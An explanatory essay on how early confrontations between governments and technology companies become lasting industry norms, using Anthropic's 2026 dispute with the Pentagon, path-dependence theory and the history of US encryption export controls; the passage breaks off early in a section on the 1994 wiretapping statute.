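# How Early Confrontations Between Governments and AI Companies Set Lasting Industry Norms

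## Usage policies, government pressure and why a first outcome may last

In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, refused a contract term that would have let the US Department of Defense put Claude to "any lawful use". The department, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, would contract only with AI companies that accepted this term, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. Every rival then had to decide what it would sign. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached its own agreement with the department a day later, according to Big Technology's *Dario’s Choice and Anthropic’s Future* (2026).

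The companies' actions in those few days may become the standard way of selling AI to governments, or they may no longer matter when the next round of contracts comes up. Governments and technology companies have had similar disputes since at least the early 1990s. Some set industry practice for decades, and others had little effect after a few years.

### Usage policies and usage limits

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, develop general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current technology. Most of their customers send requests to a model over a network instead of receiving a copy, and agree to the company's terms when they sign up. Those terms include a usage policy, the company's rules for what customers may and may not do with its models.

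A usage limit is a specific prohibition in a usage policy or a contract. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon concerned two such limits, on mass domestic surveillance and on fully autonomous weapons. PPC Land (2026) reported that Amodei said the company had no objection to roughly 98 to 99 per cent of uses.

Some limits only repeat the law, such as a ban on using a model for fraud, and an honest government customer loses nothing by accepting them. Disputes arise over limits that forbid something the law permits, or something on which the law is unsettled, and an "any lawful use" clause removes exactly those. A limit is also only a written rule. Separately, a model may decline a request because of how its developer trained it (a model refusal), and a company can have the contractual ban without the trained behaviour, or the reverse.

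### Buying, asking, regulating, compelling, punishing

A private customer who dislikes a company's usage limit can negotiate or go elsewhere. A government can also press the company by making laws, running investigations and deciding who may sell to its agencies.

Government purchasing can set norms for AI companies, even though it looks like the mildest form of pressure. The Pentagon is the federal government's largest purchaser of technology, and its contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* pointed out. A supplier that has rewritten its terms for the biggest customer has little reason to keep a second set for the others. By March 2026, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had draft guidance that included "all lawful uses" language.

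A company can refuse when a government only asks. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption module with key escrow, which keeps copies of encryption keys where the authorities can obtain them. The proposal had effectively failed by 1996, as Lee, Loring and Ryan recount in *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026).

Regulation binds a whole industry at once. Examples include American export controls on encryption and the 1994 statute that required telephone companies to build in lawful intercept, the technical ability to hand communications to the authorities under a legal order.

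Compulsion means that the government orders a particular company to act. In 2016, the FBI obtained such an order against Apple, requiring it to write software to bypass an iPhone's protections. The government can also use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. By Amodei's account, the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

Punishing a company does not by itself get the government what it asked for, but it shows other companies that refusal can be expensive. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets it exclude a supplier's products from its systems and from its contractors' work for it. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, interpreted the designation as covering only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Customers were less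 sure. Axios reported that Anthropic's lawyer told a court at least 100 of them had asked to pause or cancel. Courts have since split over the designation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, covered a California ruling that it was unlawful retaliation. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported that an appeals court in Washington let a parallel designation stand in a 2–1 ruling.

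These methods overlap. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office quoted by Axios, says the Trump administration has regulated AI while speaking against regulation, using measures including trade restrictions, immigration controls, equity stakes in chosen firms and the redirection of research money. Most of these can serve as a reward or a penalty. Lee and colleagues see an escalation over three decades, from proposals to court orders to compulsion by the executive branch. But there are only a handful of cases, and Congress was already writing technical requirements into law in the 1990s, so the order may have more to do with which tools were available at the time.

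The methods also differ in what they leave behind. A purchase leaves contract language that the next official can copy. A statute stays in force until a legislature repeals it. A court order may leave a precedent, or nothing if the case ends early. A failed request may leave only people's memory of who refused.

### What a norm is, and when it is durable

An industry norm is a practice that companies follow and expect each other to follow, whether or not a law requires it. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), which studies norms among states, defines a norm in more moral terms, as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". It stresses the "oughtness" of a norm and the disapproval that people meet when they break one.

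Shared behaviour alone does not prove a norm. If five companies sign the same clause because each needs the revenue, and nobody would think worse of a sixth that declined, they have a common interest but no norm. Finnemore and Sikkink look for justifications. When the United States explained at length why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, its explanation was evidence of a norm against them, since without one it would not have needed to give a reason. The same test works for AI companies. If a company drops a usage limit and publishes a long defence of the decision, the defence shows that the limit had some force as a norm. If it drops the limit silently and nobody complains, the limit probably had no such force.

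One objection is that norm research is circular. *Finnemore and Sikkink*, adambrown.info's critical summary of the article, makes a charge of "gross tautology" because the existence of slavery is used as evidence for the norm that supposedly made slavery possible. The charge seems fair against the slavery example but weaker against the method, because Finnemore and Sikkink insist on evidence for a norm that is separate from the conduct it is meant to explain.

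They also observe that nobody who promotes a norm thinks it is bad. An early confrontation could therefore leave AI companies with a norm of giving the government whatever the law allows or a norm of refusing certain uses.

A durable norm passes three tests:

- Rivals copy it, including companies that had no part in the original fight.
- It outlasts a change of government, so that new officials inherit the practice and leave it alone.
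- It holds when keeping it is costly.

The cost test is the hardest to apply, because refusal can be profitable. After Anthropic turned the Pentagon down, Claude rose to the top of the app-store chart for the first time, though Big Technology estimated that the company faced losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly billions. A limit has not yet been tested if it brings in more customers than it drives away. The rivalry test matters because a government loses very little if it can get the same thing from another supplier, and a limit that only one company keeps is more like part of that company's brand than an industry norm.

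### Increasing returns

The best-developed explanation of why an early result should make a similar later one more likely comes from economics. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and no driver cares which side of the road to use. At first people drive on both sides. Once one side gets well ahead by chance, perhaps because a dog ran into the road at the right moment, the advantage of joining it grows quickly, and eventually everyone drives there.

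Arthur concluded from the island example that the winning side need not be the better one. Once one side has won, small inducements to individual drivers will no longer shift anyone, and even an observer who knew every driver's preferences could not have predicted the result. He warned against crediting the outcome to its "superiority" afterwards, and that warning is also useful for anyone who looks back at an industry practice and finds it natural.

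Social scientists call this path dependence, but they use the term loosely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, separates two meanings. In the broad one, earlier events affect later ones in some way. In the narrow one, which Pierson adopts, each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative keeps getting harder. An early defeat that provokes the loser to come back with stronger methods fits only the broad meaning, because it does not reinforce the first outcome. Lee and colleagues interpret Google's 2018 withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, in this way. In their reading, the Pentagon concluded that it could not rely on voluntary cooperation.

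Arthur identified four sources of self-reinforcement in technology, and Pierson extended them to institutions. All four have some counterpart in the market for government AI, though the strength of each counterpart is a guess.

Set-up costs are one reason a first outcome may last. Lawyers who have negotiated an acceptable clause, and engineers who have built a product around it, would rather reuse that work than start again. Learning has a similar effect, as officials and company staff get used to running a system under particular terms. A third reason is coordination, which makes a choice worth more because others have made it. The economic history entry *Path Dependence* gives the standard example of a railway that gains from using the same track gauge as its neighbours. A contractor that combines several companies' models in one product would likewise find it easier if they all came on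 the same terms. The last reason is expectation. If a supplier thinks everyone will accept a clause within a year, it has little reason to hold out, because it would expect to lose a year's business and then accept the clause anyway.

### An urn with numbers

The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows how much an early event can affect later ones. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Here, a red draw represents a confrontation in which the company keeps its usage limit, and a blue draw represents one in which the government gets the term it wants.

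The share of red balls fluctuates at first and then settles, but the final share varies from run to run. Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* gives the exact distribution of this long-run share. If the urn starts with *a* red and *b* blue balls, the distribution is Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density at a share *x* is proportional to *x*^(*a*−1) · (1−*x*)^(*b*−1). With one ball of each colour, the density is flat, so every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

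Suppose the first draw is red. The urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the long-run share of red, *x*, has density 2*x* and mean 2/3. The chance that this share ends below one half is 1/2 squared, or 1/4, so the first draw raises the probability of a long-run red majority from 1/2 to 3/4.

A red draw has much less effect than before if the urn already holds six balls of each colour. It makes the count seven to six, so the expected long-run share of red becomes 7/13, about 0.54, and the chance of a red majority is about 0.61. Raising the expected share to 2/3 from six of each would take six red draws in a row, which happens less than 4 per cent of the time.

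| Urn before the draw | After one red draw | Average long-run share of red | Chance that red ends above half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 red, 1 blue | 2 red, 1 blue | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| 6 red, 6 blue | 7 red, 6 blue | 7/13 | about 0.61 |

Early events therefore affect the outcome more than later ones, but they do not decide it. After a red first draw, blue still ends up ahead in one run out of four.

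The urn's outcome is never completely fixed, since there is always a blue ball left that could be drawn. Pierson suspects that many social processes have just two end states instead of a range, and Arthur's own model behaves like that. Two kinds of buyer arrive in random order, one preferring technology A and the other technology B, and both value a technology more with each earlier buyer who chose it. While the two technologies are close, buyers follow their own taste and the lead rises and falls. A buyer who prefers B gets *a* + *s*·*n*_A from A and *b* + *s*·*n*_B from B, where *b* is larger than *a* and *n*_A and *n*_B count the earlier choices. This buyer switches to A once A's lead, *n*_A − *n*_B, exceeds (*b* − *a*)/*s*, and from then on everybody chooses A.

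If the switch comes when either technology leads by five, each has an even chance of winning from a level start. A lead of one raises the leader's chances to 6 in 10, a lead of four raises them to 9 in 10, and a lead of five makes winning certain.

If AI companies take the place of the buyers, with some inclined to keep their limits and others to accept the government's terms, the model shows how a company might sign against its own preference because enough others have. The fit is far from perfect. Arthur's buyers make one permanent choice and nobody promotes either technology, whereas government contracts come up for renewal and a government can reward the choice it wants. The published version of the work, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that expectations about what later adopters will choose can make the lock-in worse.

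### Why politics is prone to it

Markets have some protection against bad early choices because a better product can attract investors and displace a worse one. Pierson argues that politics has much less of this protection, which makes political outcomes harder to reverse than economic ones. Agencies rarely close because a competitor does the job better. Results are difficult to measure, so mistakes can go unnoticed for years. The people who design rules often make them hard to change in order to bind whoever holds office next.

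Officials also have short time horizons. David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined in 1981 to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. An official who inherits a working contract clause has a similar reason to leave it alone, because renegotiating it takes effort now and any benefit goes to a successor.

In Pierson's account of path dependence, but not in Arthur's, a party that wins authority early can use it to change the rules in its own favour, so that a small advantage grows. If a government gets its preferred term from one supplier and then writes it into its purchasing rules, the next supplier negotiates with that term already in place.

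The same authority can also break a path. Pierson's example is Britain's move to metric units. The main difficulty was getting everyone to switch together, which a market would have struggled to do but the government could order. Usage policies written into contracts are easier to change than rules built into hardware across a country, and a government that buys from only a few suppliers can ask all of them to change their contracts in the same month. An early agreement on contract terms is therefore likely to be less secure than an early agreement on how to build a network, unless something else holds it in place.

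Pierson argues that a path lasts only until something erodes the mechanism that reproduces it, and quotes the economist Douglass North's statement that path dependence "is not a story of inevitability".

### The life cycle of a norm

Increasing returns explain why keeping an existing arrangement becomes attractive, but they explain less well how persuasion and reputation influence companies. Finnemore and Sikkink describe three stages in the development of a norm. In the first, norm entrepreneurs, who are people with strong convictions, try to persuade others to adopt a new standard. If enough of them adopt it, the norm passes a tipping point and enters a cascade, in which others join because they want to belong, to look legitimate or to be well thought of. In the last stage, the norm becomes so ordinary that nobody discusses it.

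Women's suffrage followed this pattern. It took more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 for twenty states to adopt it, each under strong pressure from a movement at home. About 48 more followed in the twenty years after 1930, many without such pressure. Twenty was about a third of the states then in existence, and Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third have joined. The campaign against land mines also fits the pattern. About 60 states, roughly a third, supported a ban by May 1997, and 124 had accepted the treaty by the end of that year. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a tentative hypothesis and concede that nobody has a theory of why norms tip when they do.

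A third of a five-company industry is two companies, and it would be rash to assume the figure applies there. Finnemore and Sikkink's second idea applies better. They argue that some states are critical, meaning that the norm's purpose fails without them. France and Britain were critical to the land mine ban because they produced mines, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. Yet the ban spread even though the United States stayed out, because every country that gave up its mines still did some good.

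Usage limits are different because a norm of refusal works only if every supplier good enough for the job follows it. If four capable suppliers refuse to let a government use their models for mass surveillance and a fifth agrees, the government can still carry out the surveillance. A norm of acceptance needs far less agreement to have its effect. This imbalance puts any shared limit at a disadvantage from the start, though it shrinks if the willing supplier's model is much worse or if the government wants several suppliers for the same work.

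A norm's content may also affect whether it succeeds. Clear, specific norms seem to do better than vague ones, as do norms against bodily harm to innocent people, especially when the chain from cause to effect is short. New norms also benefit from resembling accepted ones. The ban on chemical weapons, for example, drew on an older prohibition of poison. A limit on weapons that kill without a human decision has some of these features. It is less clear what a limit on "mass" surveillance would cover, and the harm is harder to picture.

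### Would it have happened anyway?

Suppose a company refuses a government's demand, the government gives up, and ten years later the whole industry behaves as that company did. The refusal may have set the norm, but three other explanations could account for the same facts. The technology may have made any other outcome unworkable, one side may have held more power and been bound to prevail eventually, or the companies may have been doing what was most profitable. In each of these three cases, the industry would have ended up in the same place whoever won the first confrontation.

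In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis raised a version of this objection against Arthur and others. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people later regret the choice, but nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, people knew of a better option and could have reached it, but didn't take it. They think the third kind is rare, because anyone who sees a better option stands to gain by moving others to it. They argue that VHS did not beat a better video format by luck.

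Pierson replies to this objection in two ways. First, early accidents matter for explaining an outcome even where no one made an avoidable mistake. Second, the mechanisms that correct markets, such as patents and venture capital, do little for political institutions. Both points seem right about lock-in in politics, but they do not fully answer the objection for usage policies, which operate partly in a market. A supplier that expects to profit from breaking with an industry practice can do so at the next contract.

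The chance that the urn's first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance of two heads is also 1/3 for a coin whose bias was picked before the first toss, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the two set-ups match for every longer sequence too. Statisticians use this equivalence, and *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) treats the urn as a description of what an observer learns, not as a process in which early draws affect later ones. The record of results therefore can't show whether the first outcome helped cause the later ones, as in the urn, or only hinted at a bias that was there all along, as with the coin.

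Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the sequence. An early result caused by an accident is valuable because the accident carries no information about the underlying conditions. Cases that began in similar conditions but ended differently are also valuable.

| What decided the outcome | What one would expect to find | When the practice should give way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical facts | The same result wherever the technology is the same, whoever won the first dispute | When the technology changes |
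| Balance of power | The stronger side prevails each time, whatever happened before | When leverage shifts |
| Commercial interest | Companies with similar customers choose alike | When the money points the other way |
| The first outcome itself | Different results from similar starting conditions | When the cost of changing course falls |

There are few real cases, and they will mix these. Pierson admits that the familiar problem of too many variables and too few cases gets worse when the order of events also matters.

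The cases that people remember are also a poor sample. Finnemore and Sikkink note that many of the activists who won votes for women also ran a powerful campaign for temperance, which never reached its tipping point. Someone who studied only suffrage would conclude that determined campaigners succeed. Even careful research can have this problem. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on 58 American voluntary associations, every one that had ever enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades. That is impressive persistence, but by design the count excludes associations that never grew that large.

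Records of disputes between governments and technology companies have the same gap, and they probably omit more agreements than refusals. A public refusal produces court filings and open letters, while a company that agrees to a request in a private meeting may leave no record.

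## How the spread of encryption ended US export controls

The dispute over encryption exports left a fuller public record than most because much of it took place in published regulations, court opinions and congressional hearings. It also led to clearly looser controls. In 1990 an American company generally needed a licence for each foreign sale of strong encryption. By the end of 2000 it could sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most of the world after a single government review.

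### Keys and key length

An encryption program scrambles a message using an algorithm, which may be public, and a key, a string of bits that the users keep secret. Someone without the key can try every possible one. An *n*-bit key has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work.

A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) estimated that a personal computer of 1992 could find such a key in about a month. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same computer would have needed up to about 5,500 years. But 65,536 such computers could split the work and finish in about a month, and fewer would be needed if they were faster.

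Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret key over an open line. Its keys must be longer than ordinary keys to be equally secure, because each contains a very large number, and an attacker can do arithmetic on that number instead of trying every key. A 512-bit public key is therefore much weaker than it sounds. By Diffie and Landau's conversion, a public key needs about 650 bits to match an ordinary 64-bit key.

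### How a program came to need an arms licence

After the Second World War, almost all customers for cryptography were military, so the United States put it on the Munitions List, alongside weapons. Cryptography stayed on the list long after banks and computer companies began to need it. The State Department ran the list and took advice on cryptography from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

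The NSA had reason to dislike even weak encryption if enough people used it. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. Encryption marks a message as interesting only while few people use it. Once many people encrypt, the equipment can no longer sort messages by their content, and recordings accumulate.

Congress asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. The council's committee spoke to senior officials, and its report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), concluded that the controls had two main purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption, and they let the government see and influence what companies were building, since every exporter had to submit its product for approval. Intelligence officials already accepted that their ability to intercept would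 decline in the long run. They were trying to delay that decline, so it would be unfair to judge the policy as if they had expected to stop encryption forever.

A company that wanted to sell a strongly encrypted email program abroad had to apply to the State Department, naming the product and the customer. Companies that sold through resellers often did not know who the final customer would be. Approval could take weeks or months. The department could refuse on very general grounds, even if a foreign rival sold the same thing, and no court could review the refusal.

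A company could instead get its product moved to the Commerce Department, which regulated goods with both civilian and military uses. Commerce reviewed a product once, normally had to decide within 120 days, and had to consider whether foreigners could buy an equivalent elsewhere. Under a 1992 agreement with the software industry, the State Department released mass-market programs to Commerce if they used 40-bit keys and one of two approved algorithms. Any public key used to exchange the secret key could be at most 512 bits long. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a key, then compared the encrypted result with the correct one. It set out the technical conditions in a departmental newsletter, so it could change them without asking for public comment.

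No law limited encryption inside the United States, and according to Diffie and Landau the government never seriously tried to get one. It hardly needed to, because its export controls also shaped what companies sold at home. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second version of a product was expensive, and the two versions had to work together, so many companies sold the version with weak encryption to everyone.

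### PGP, Clipper and key recovery

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote a free email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. He released it in 1991 and said he meant it for Americans, but it spread around the world. US Customs opened a formal investigation in early 1993, and a federal grand jury in California spent more than a year on the case. In 1996 prosecutors announced, without giving a reason, that they would bring no charges.

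Diffie and Landau suspect that a book of PGP's source code, published by MIT Press, had something to do with it. The book printed the program's text as a programmer writes it, in a typeface that scanners could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, so a prosecutor would have had to explain to a jury why the same text was a munition on a disk but not in print.

Two months after the Customs investigation began, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip whose first version was for telephones. It had an 80-bit key, compared with 56 bits for DES, the existing federal standard, but federal agencies would hold the keys in escrow and release them to police who had a court order. The government adopted Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994, but few people bought it. That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that the escrow mechanism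 had a fundamental flaw.

Lee and colleagues date Clipper's failure to 1996, which is more accurate for the chip than for the policy behind it. In July 1996 the White House proposed that private companies could hold the keys instead of federal agencies. It called this "key recovery" because "key escrow" had a bad name. In October it offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building or marketing products with key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put this offer into effect. Companies had to renew the permission every six months by showing progress against agreed milestones.

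At first the trade worked. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty members. The vice-president's office thought it had a "critical mass". Yet Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security and belonged to the alliance, attacked key recovery in *The New York Times* in September 1997. He later told Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, that some members had joined because they did not want to say no, while others genuinely wanted to help. At least some of the companies had signed to get export permission, so the size of the alliance was not proof that key recovery had become an industry norm.

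The same rule moved civilian encryption from the State Department to Commerce, as President Clinton had ordered on 15 November 1996. The White House (1996) justified the move by citing the growing civilian use of encryption and the market's value to the American economy. Industry had wanted this for years, but the change was smaller than it looked. State Department staff moved to Commerce too, and the Justice Department gained a part in reviewing licences. Clinton also exempted encryption from the usual Commerce rule on foreign availability, so it did not help exporters to show that a foreign company sold an equivalent product. A memorandum printed with Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) provided for returning encryption to the Munitions List if a future export statute did not allow adequate controls.

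Key recovery also needed foreign governments to take part, because few foreign customers would buy encryption that American officials could decrypt. In May 1997 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key recovery, and the European Commission rejected it that October. In September 1998 the administration allowed exports of 56-bit encryption without requiring any commitment to key recovery.

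| Date | Longest key a company could generally export | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 40 bits | Approved algorithm and a government test |
| December 1996 | 56 bits | A commitment to key recovery, renewed every six months |
| September 1998 | 56 bits | No key-recovery commitment |
| January 2000 | Any length | One technical review; a licence for many sales to foreign governments |

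### What the courts decided

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for the paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. Later that year she ruled that the munitions rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint (a requirement to get the government's permission before publishing). In 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce rules, but suspended her order while the government appealed.

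In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had "boundless discretion" over scientific publication, that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and that no court could review a refusal. The majority stressed that its holding was narrow. It did not find that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. It thought that controls on encryption might also affect the privacy rights of ordinary users, but left that question "for another day". The dissenting judge argued that people mostly use encryption source code as a tool, and that exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

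The decision's effect could have been much broader than its reasoning. The majority refused to rewrite the regulations line by line to save the rest, so the judgment also covered other encryption products, as the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) pointed out.

On 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit voted to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, so it was no longer a precedent. The larger panel never heard the case. The government issued new rules in January 2000, and in April the court sent the case back to Patel, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records. Bernstein challenged the new rules too. At a hearing in 2002 a government lawyer promised not to enforce several parts of them against researchers, and Patel relied on those promises when she dismissed the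 case in 2003. She did not decide whether the current rules were constitutional, as Bernstein (2003) pointed out in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the export rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. He lost in the district court in 1998. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it. It did not decide whether the export rules met this standard, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider whether Junger could challenge the new regulations.

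The government won the first ruling in a third case, but the case settled nothing. Phil Karn wanted to export a disk of source code from a textbook already on sale abroad. In March 1996, a district judge in Washington dismissed his claim as a "political question". Karn appealed, but the government moved the controls to the Commerce Department before the appeal was resolved. He then made a new export request, which Commerce refused in November 1997.

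The appeals court holding that source code is protected speech remained in force, but no surviving appeals court decision found the export controls unlawful.

### The rules of January 2000

In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports passed five committees and was on its way to the House floor. On 16 September, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion, Vice-President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes by regulation. In Diffie and Landau's account, the government gave in but kept the control it would have lost if Congress had changed the law.

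The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a technical review. They could ship after 30 days unless the bureau told them otherwise. They could also sell widely sold retail products to foreign governments, but many other government sales still needed a licence. Anyone who published free source code online only had to send the bureau the web address or a copy. Companies still could not export to seven countries that Washington considered supporters of terrorism. Later that year, the bureau removed the 30-day wait and the separate rules for government customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

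Products for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. Those networks were the main target of American interception, so the intelligence agencies kept some of the export controls that mattered most to them.

### Why the government gave way

Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people who took part in the dispute or followed it closely, and most of them gave industry the main credit. Software companies, led by Microsoft, argued that foreign customers would buy encryption elsewhere if American products were weak or came with keys for the US government. In 1993, a trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. By 1998, a presidential advisory committee had reported that American companies were asking foreign partners to add the encryption to American programs.

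The companies never had to prove how much business they would lose. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at the claim and that nobody relies on the NSA for market studies. But Clinton's decision to set aside the foreign-availability rule suggests that officials expected exporters to win under it.

The interviews are weaker evidence about the lawsuits. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, recalled that its briefings never mentioned the court cases as relevant to key escrow, but his time on the committee ended in 1997, two years before the Ninth Circuit panel ruled. Jarvis and Martin were also asking why key escrow failed, not why key-length limits ended in 2000. One interviewee, Richard George of the NSA, did call the rulings the main driver. Diffie and Landau report that the government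 feared a Supreme Court defeat over source code and was delighted when Bernstein's case became moot. The 2000 rules freed most of what Bernstein and Junger had wanted to publish. The bureau gave the open-source approach to software as its reason, but the lawsuits probably played some part.

PGP worried officials less than its fame might suggest, since most people found it too hard to use. The NSA also expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. Free software in general was a bigger problem, because the controls depended on a manufacturer the government could identify and punish. Volunteers in several countries could write a program together, and if an American operating system came without encryption, foreign programmers could add it.

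Online commerce probably mattered most, because it turned encryption from a specialist product into something every internet shop and bank needed. This gave members of Congress an economic reason to care, and Gore, who was running for president, needed Silicon Valley's support. The Pentagon and other agencies also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with strong security, which companies would not build if they could not export it.

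Public demonstrations made the 56-bit limit look foolish. In June 1997 volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers found a 56-bit DES key in a contest run by RSA. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that also backed Bernstein's lawsuit, found one in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The government freed 56-bit exports two months later. It gave up little by then, as the NSA could presumably break such keys at least as well as a non-profit could. The demonstrations are more likely to have influenced buyers, who by the late 1990s wanted 128-bit keys. Longer keys cost almost nothing extra, so customers saw no reason to accept shorter ones.

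The evidence suggests that online commerce and foreign supply would have ended the controls within a few years whatever the courts did. The lawsuits and the House bill help explain why the government acted in September 1999 and why it regulated source code so lightly.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The old limits stayed in software for another fifteen years. In the 1990s, the designers of the protocol that secures web connections included "export-grade" options so that American servers could communicate with browsers that the law had limited to weak encryption. Nobody needed these options after 2000, but many programmers and server operators left them in because removing them took work and risked cutting off old equipment.

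In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Someone who controlled part of the network between a browser and a website could trick the two into using an export-grade public key of 512 bits, the limit that the State Department had set in 1992. Browsers were supposed to reject such keys, but a bug made several major browsers accept them. The attacker could then break the key in hours with about $100 of rented computing power. More than a third of web servers with browser-trusted certificates still offered export-grade keys, and the NSA's public website was affected.

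Two months later another group described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of exchanging keys. This time the weakness was in the protocol itself. Many servers also shared the same 512-bit number, so after about a week of calculations for that number, an attacker could break individual connections in a minute or two. About 8 per cent of the million most popular web domains were vulnerable.

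Americans were among those at risk in 2015, although no law had ever limited the encryption they could use within the United States. Officials can withdraw a regulation in a day, but thousands of separate organisations had to remove these ciphers. This is the switching cost that Pierson describes, and it kept the rule's effects in place when no one still defended the rule.

### Did the fight set the norm?

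Lee and colleagues argue that the Clipper dispute established the lasting principle that the government's wish for access does not automatically override engineers' judgement about which safety features a system needs. Later companies did use this argument. But Jarvis and Martin conclude that technical criticism had at most a minor effect on the decision to drop key escrow, and that officials responded mainly to the threat to American sales.

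Diffie and Landau find it hard to say whether Clipper set off the later confrontations or whether technology and markets produced all of them. Europe's experience favours the second explanation. Denmark had no encryption controls in the 1990s and France had fairly strict ones, yet by 2000 the European Union had agreed to free trade in encryption among its members and close partners. Countries that started with different policies ended up with similar ones, as one would expect if the first American confrontation had little influence. Suspicion of American spying also pushed European governments in this direction, which complicates the comparison.

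The early record also fits poorly with the idea that the first winner sets the rule. The government won the first rounds, keeping strong encryption out of most commercial products for decades and getting dozens of companies to cooperate on key recovery in 1996. Those victories did not last once selling weak encryption became expensive.

The settlement of 2000 has lasted much better. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the new Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks. The settlement had survived a change of government and a moment when defending it could have been politically risky. Jim Dempsey, a civil-liberties lawyer who took part in the dispute, told Jarvis and Martin that inertia had favoured the government in the 1990s and now favours industry. The fight probably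 helped to make strong encryption the default that any later government would have to argue against, though it may not have caused encryption to spread.

This history is only partly encouraging for AI companies that want to keep usage limits. In the 1990s, customers who could not get strong encryption from an American company could get it from a foreign one or from the internet, which weakened the government's position. But when an AI company refuses a use that the Pentagon wants, the Pentagon can turn to other suppliers, so the company has less leverage.

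## How a statute made telephone companies build in wiretapping

In October 1994, when hardly anyone was buying the Clipper Chip, Congress gave the authorities more dependable access by passing the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA). The act requires telephone companies to design their networks so that the authorities can tap them, and this requirement is still in force as of late 2026. The act also set three limits on what the government can demand. All three are still in the text, although regulators have narrowed one of them.

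### From helping with a tap to designing for one

According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), the report that accompanied the bill, the FBI asked a local telephone company to help with a wiretap soon after the federal wiretap law of 1968. The company refused, and in 1970 the Ninth Circuit agreed that the law did not require it to help. Two months later, with little debate, Congress changed the law so that courts could order such help, which left the company's victory with almost no lasting effect.

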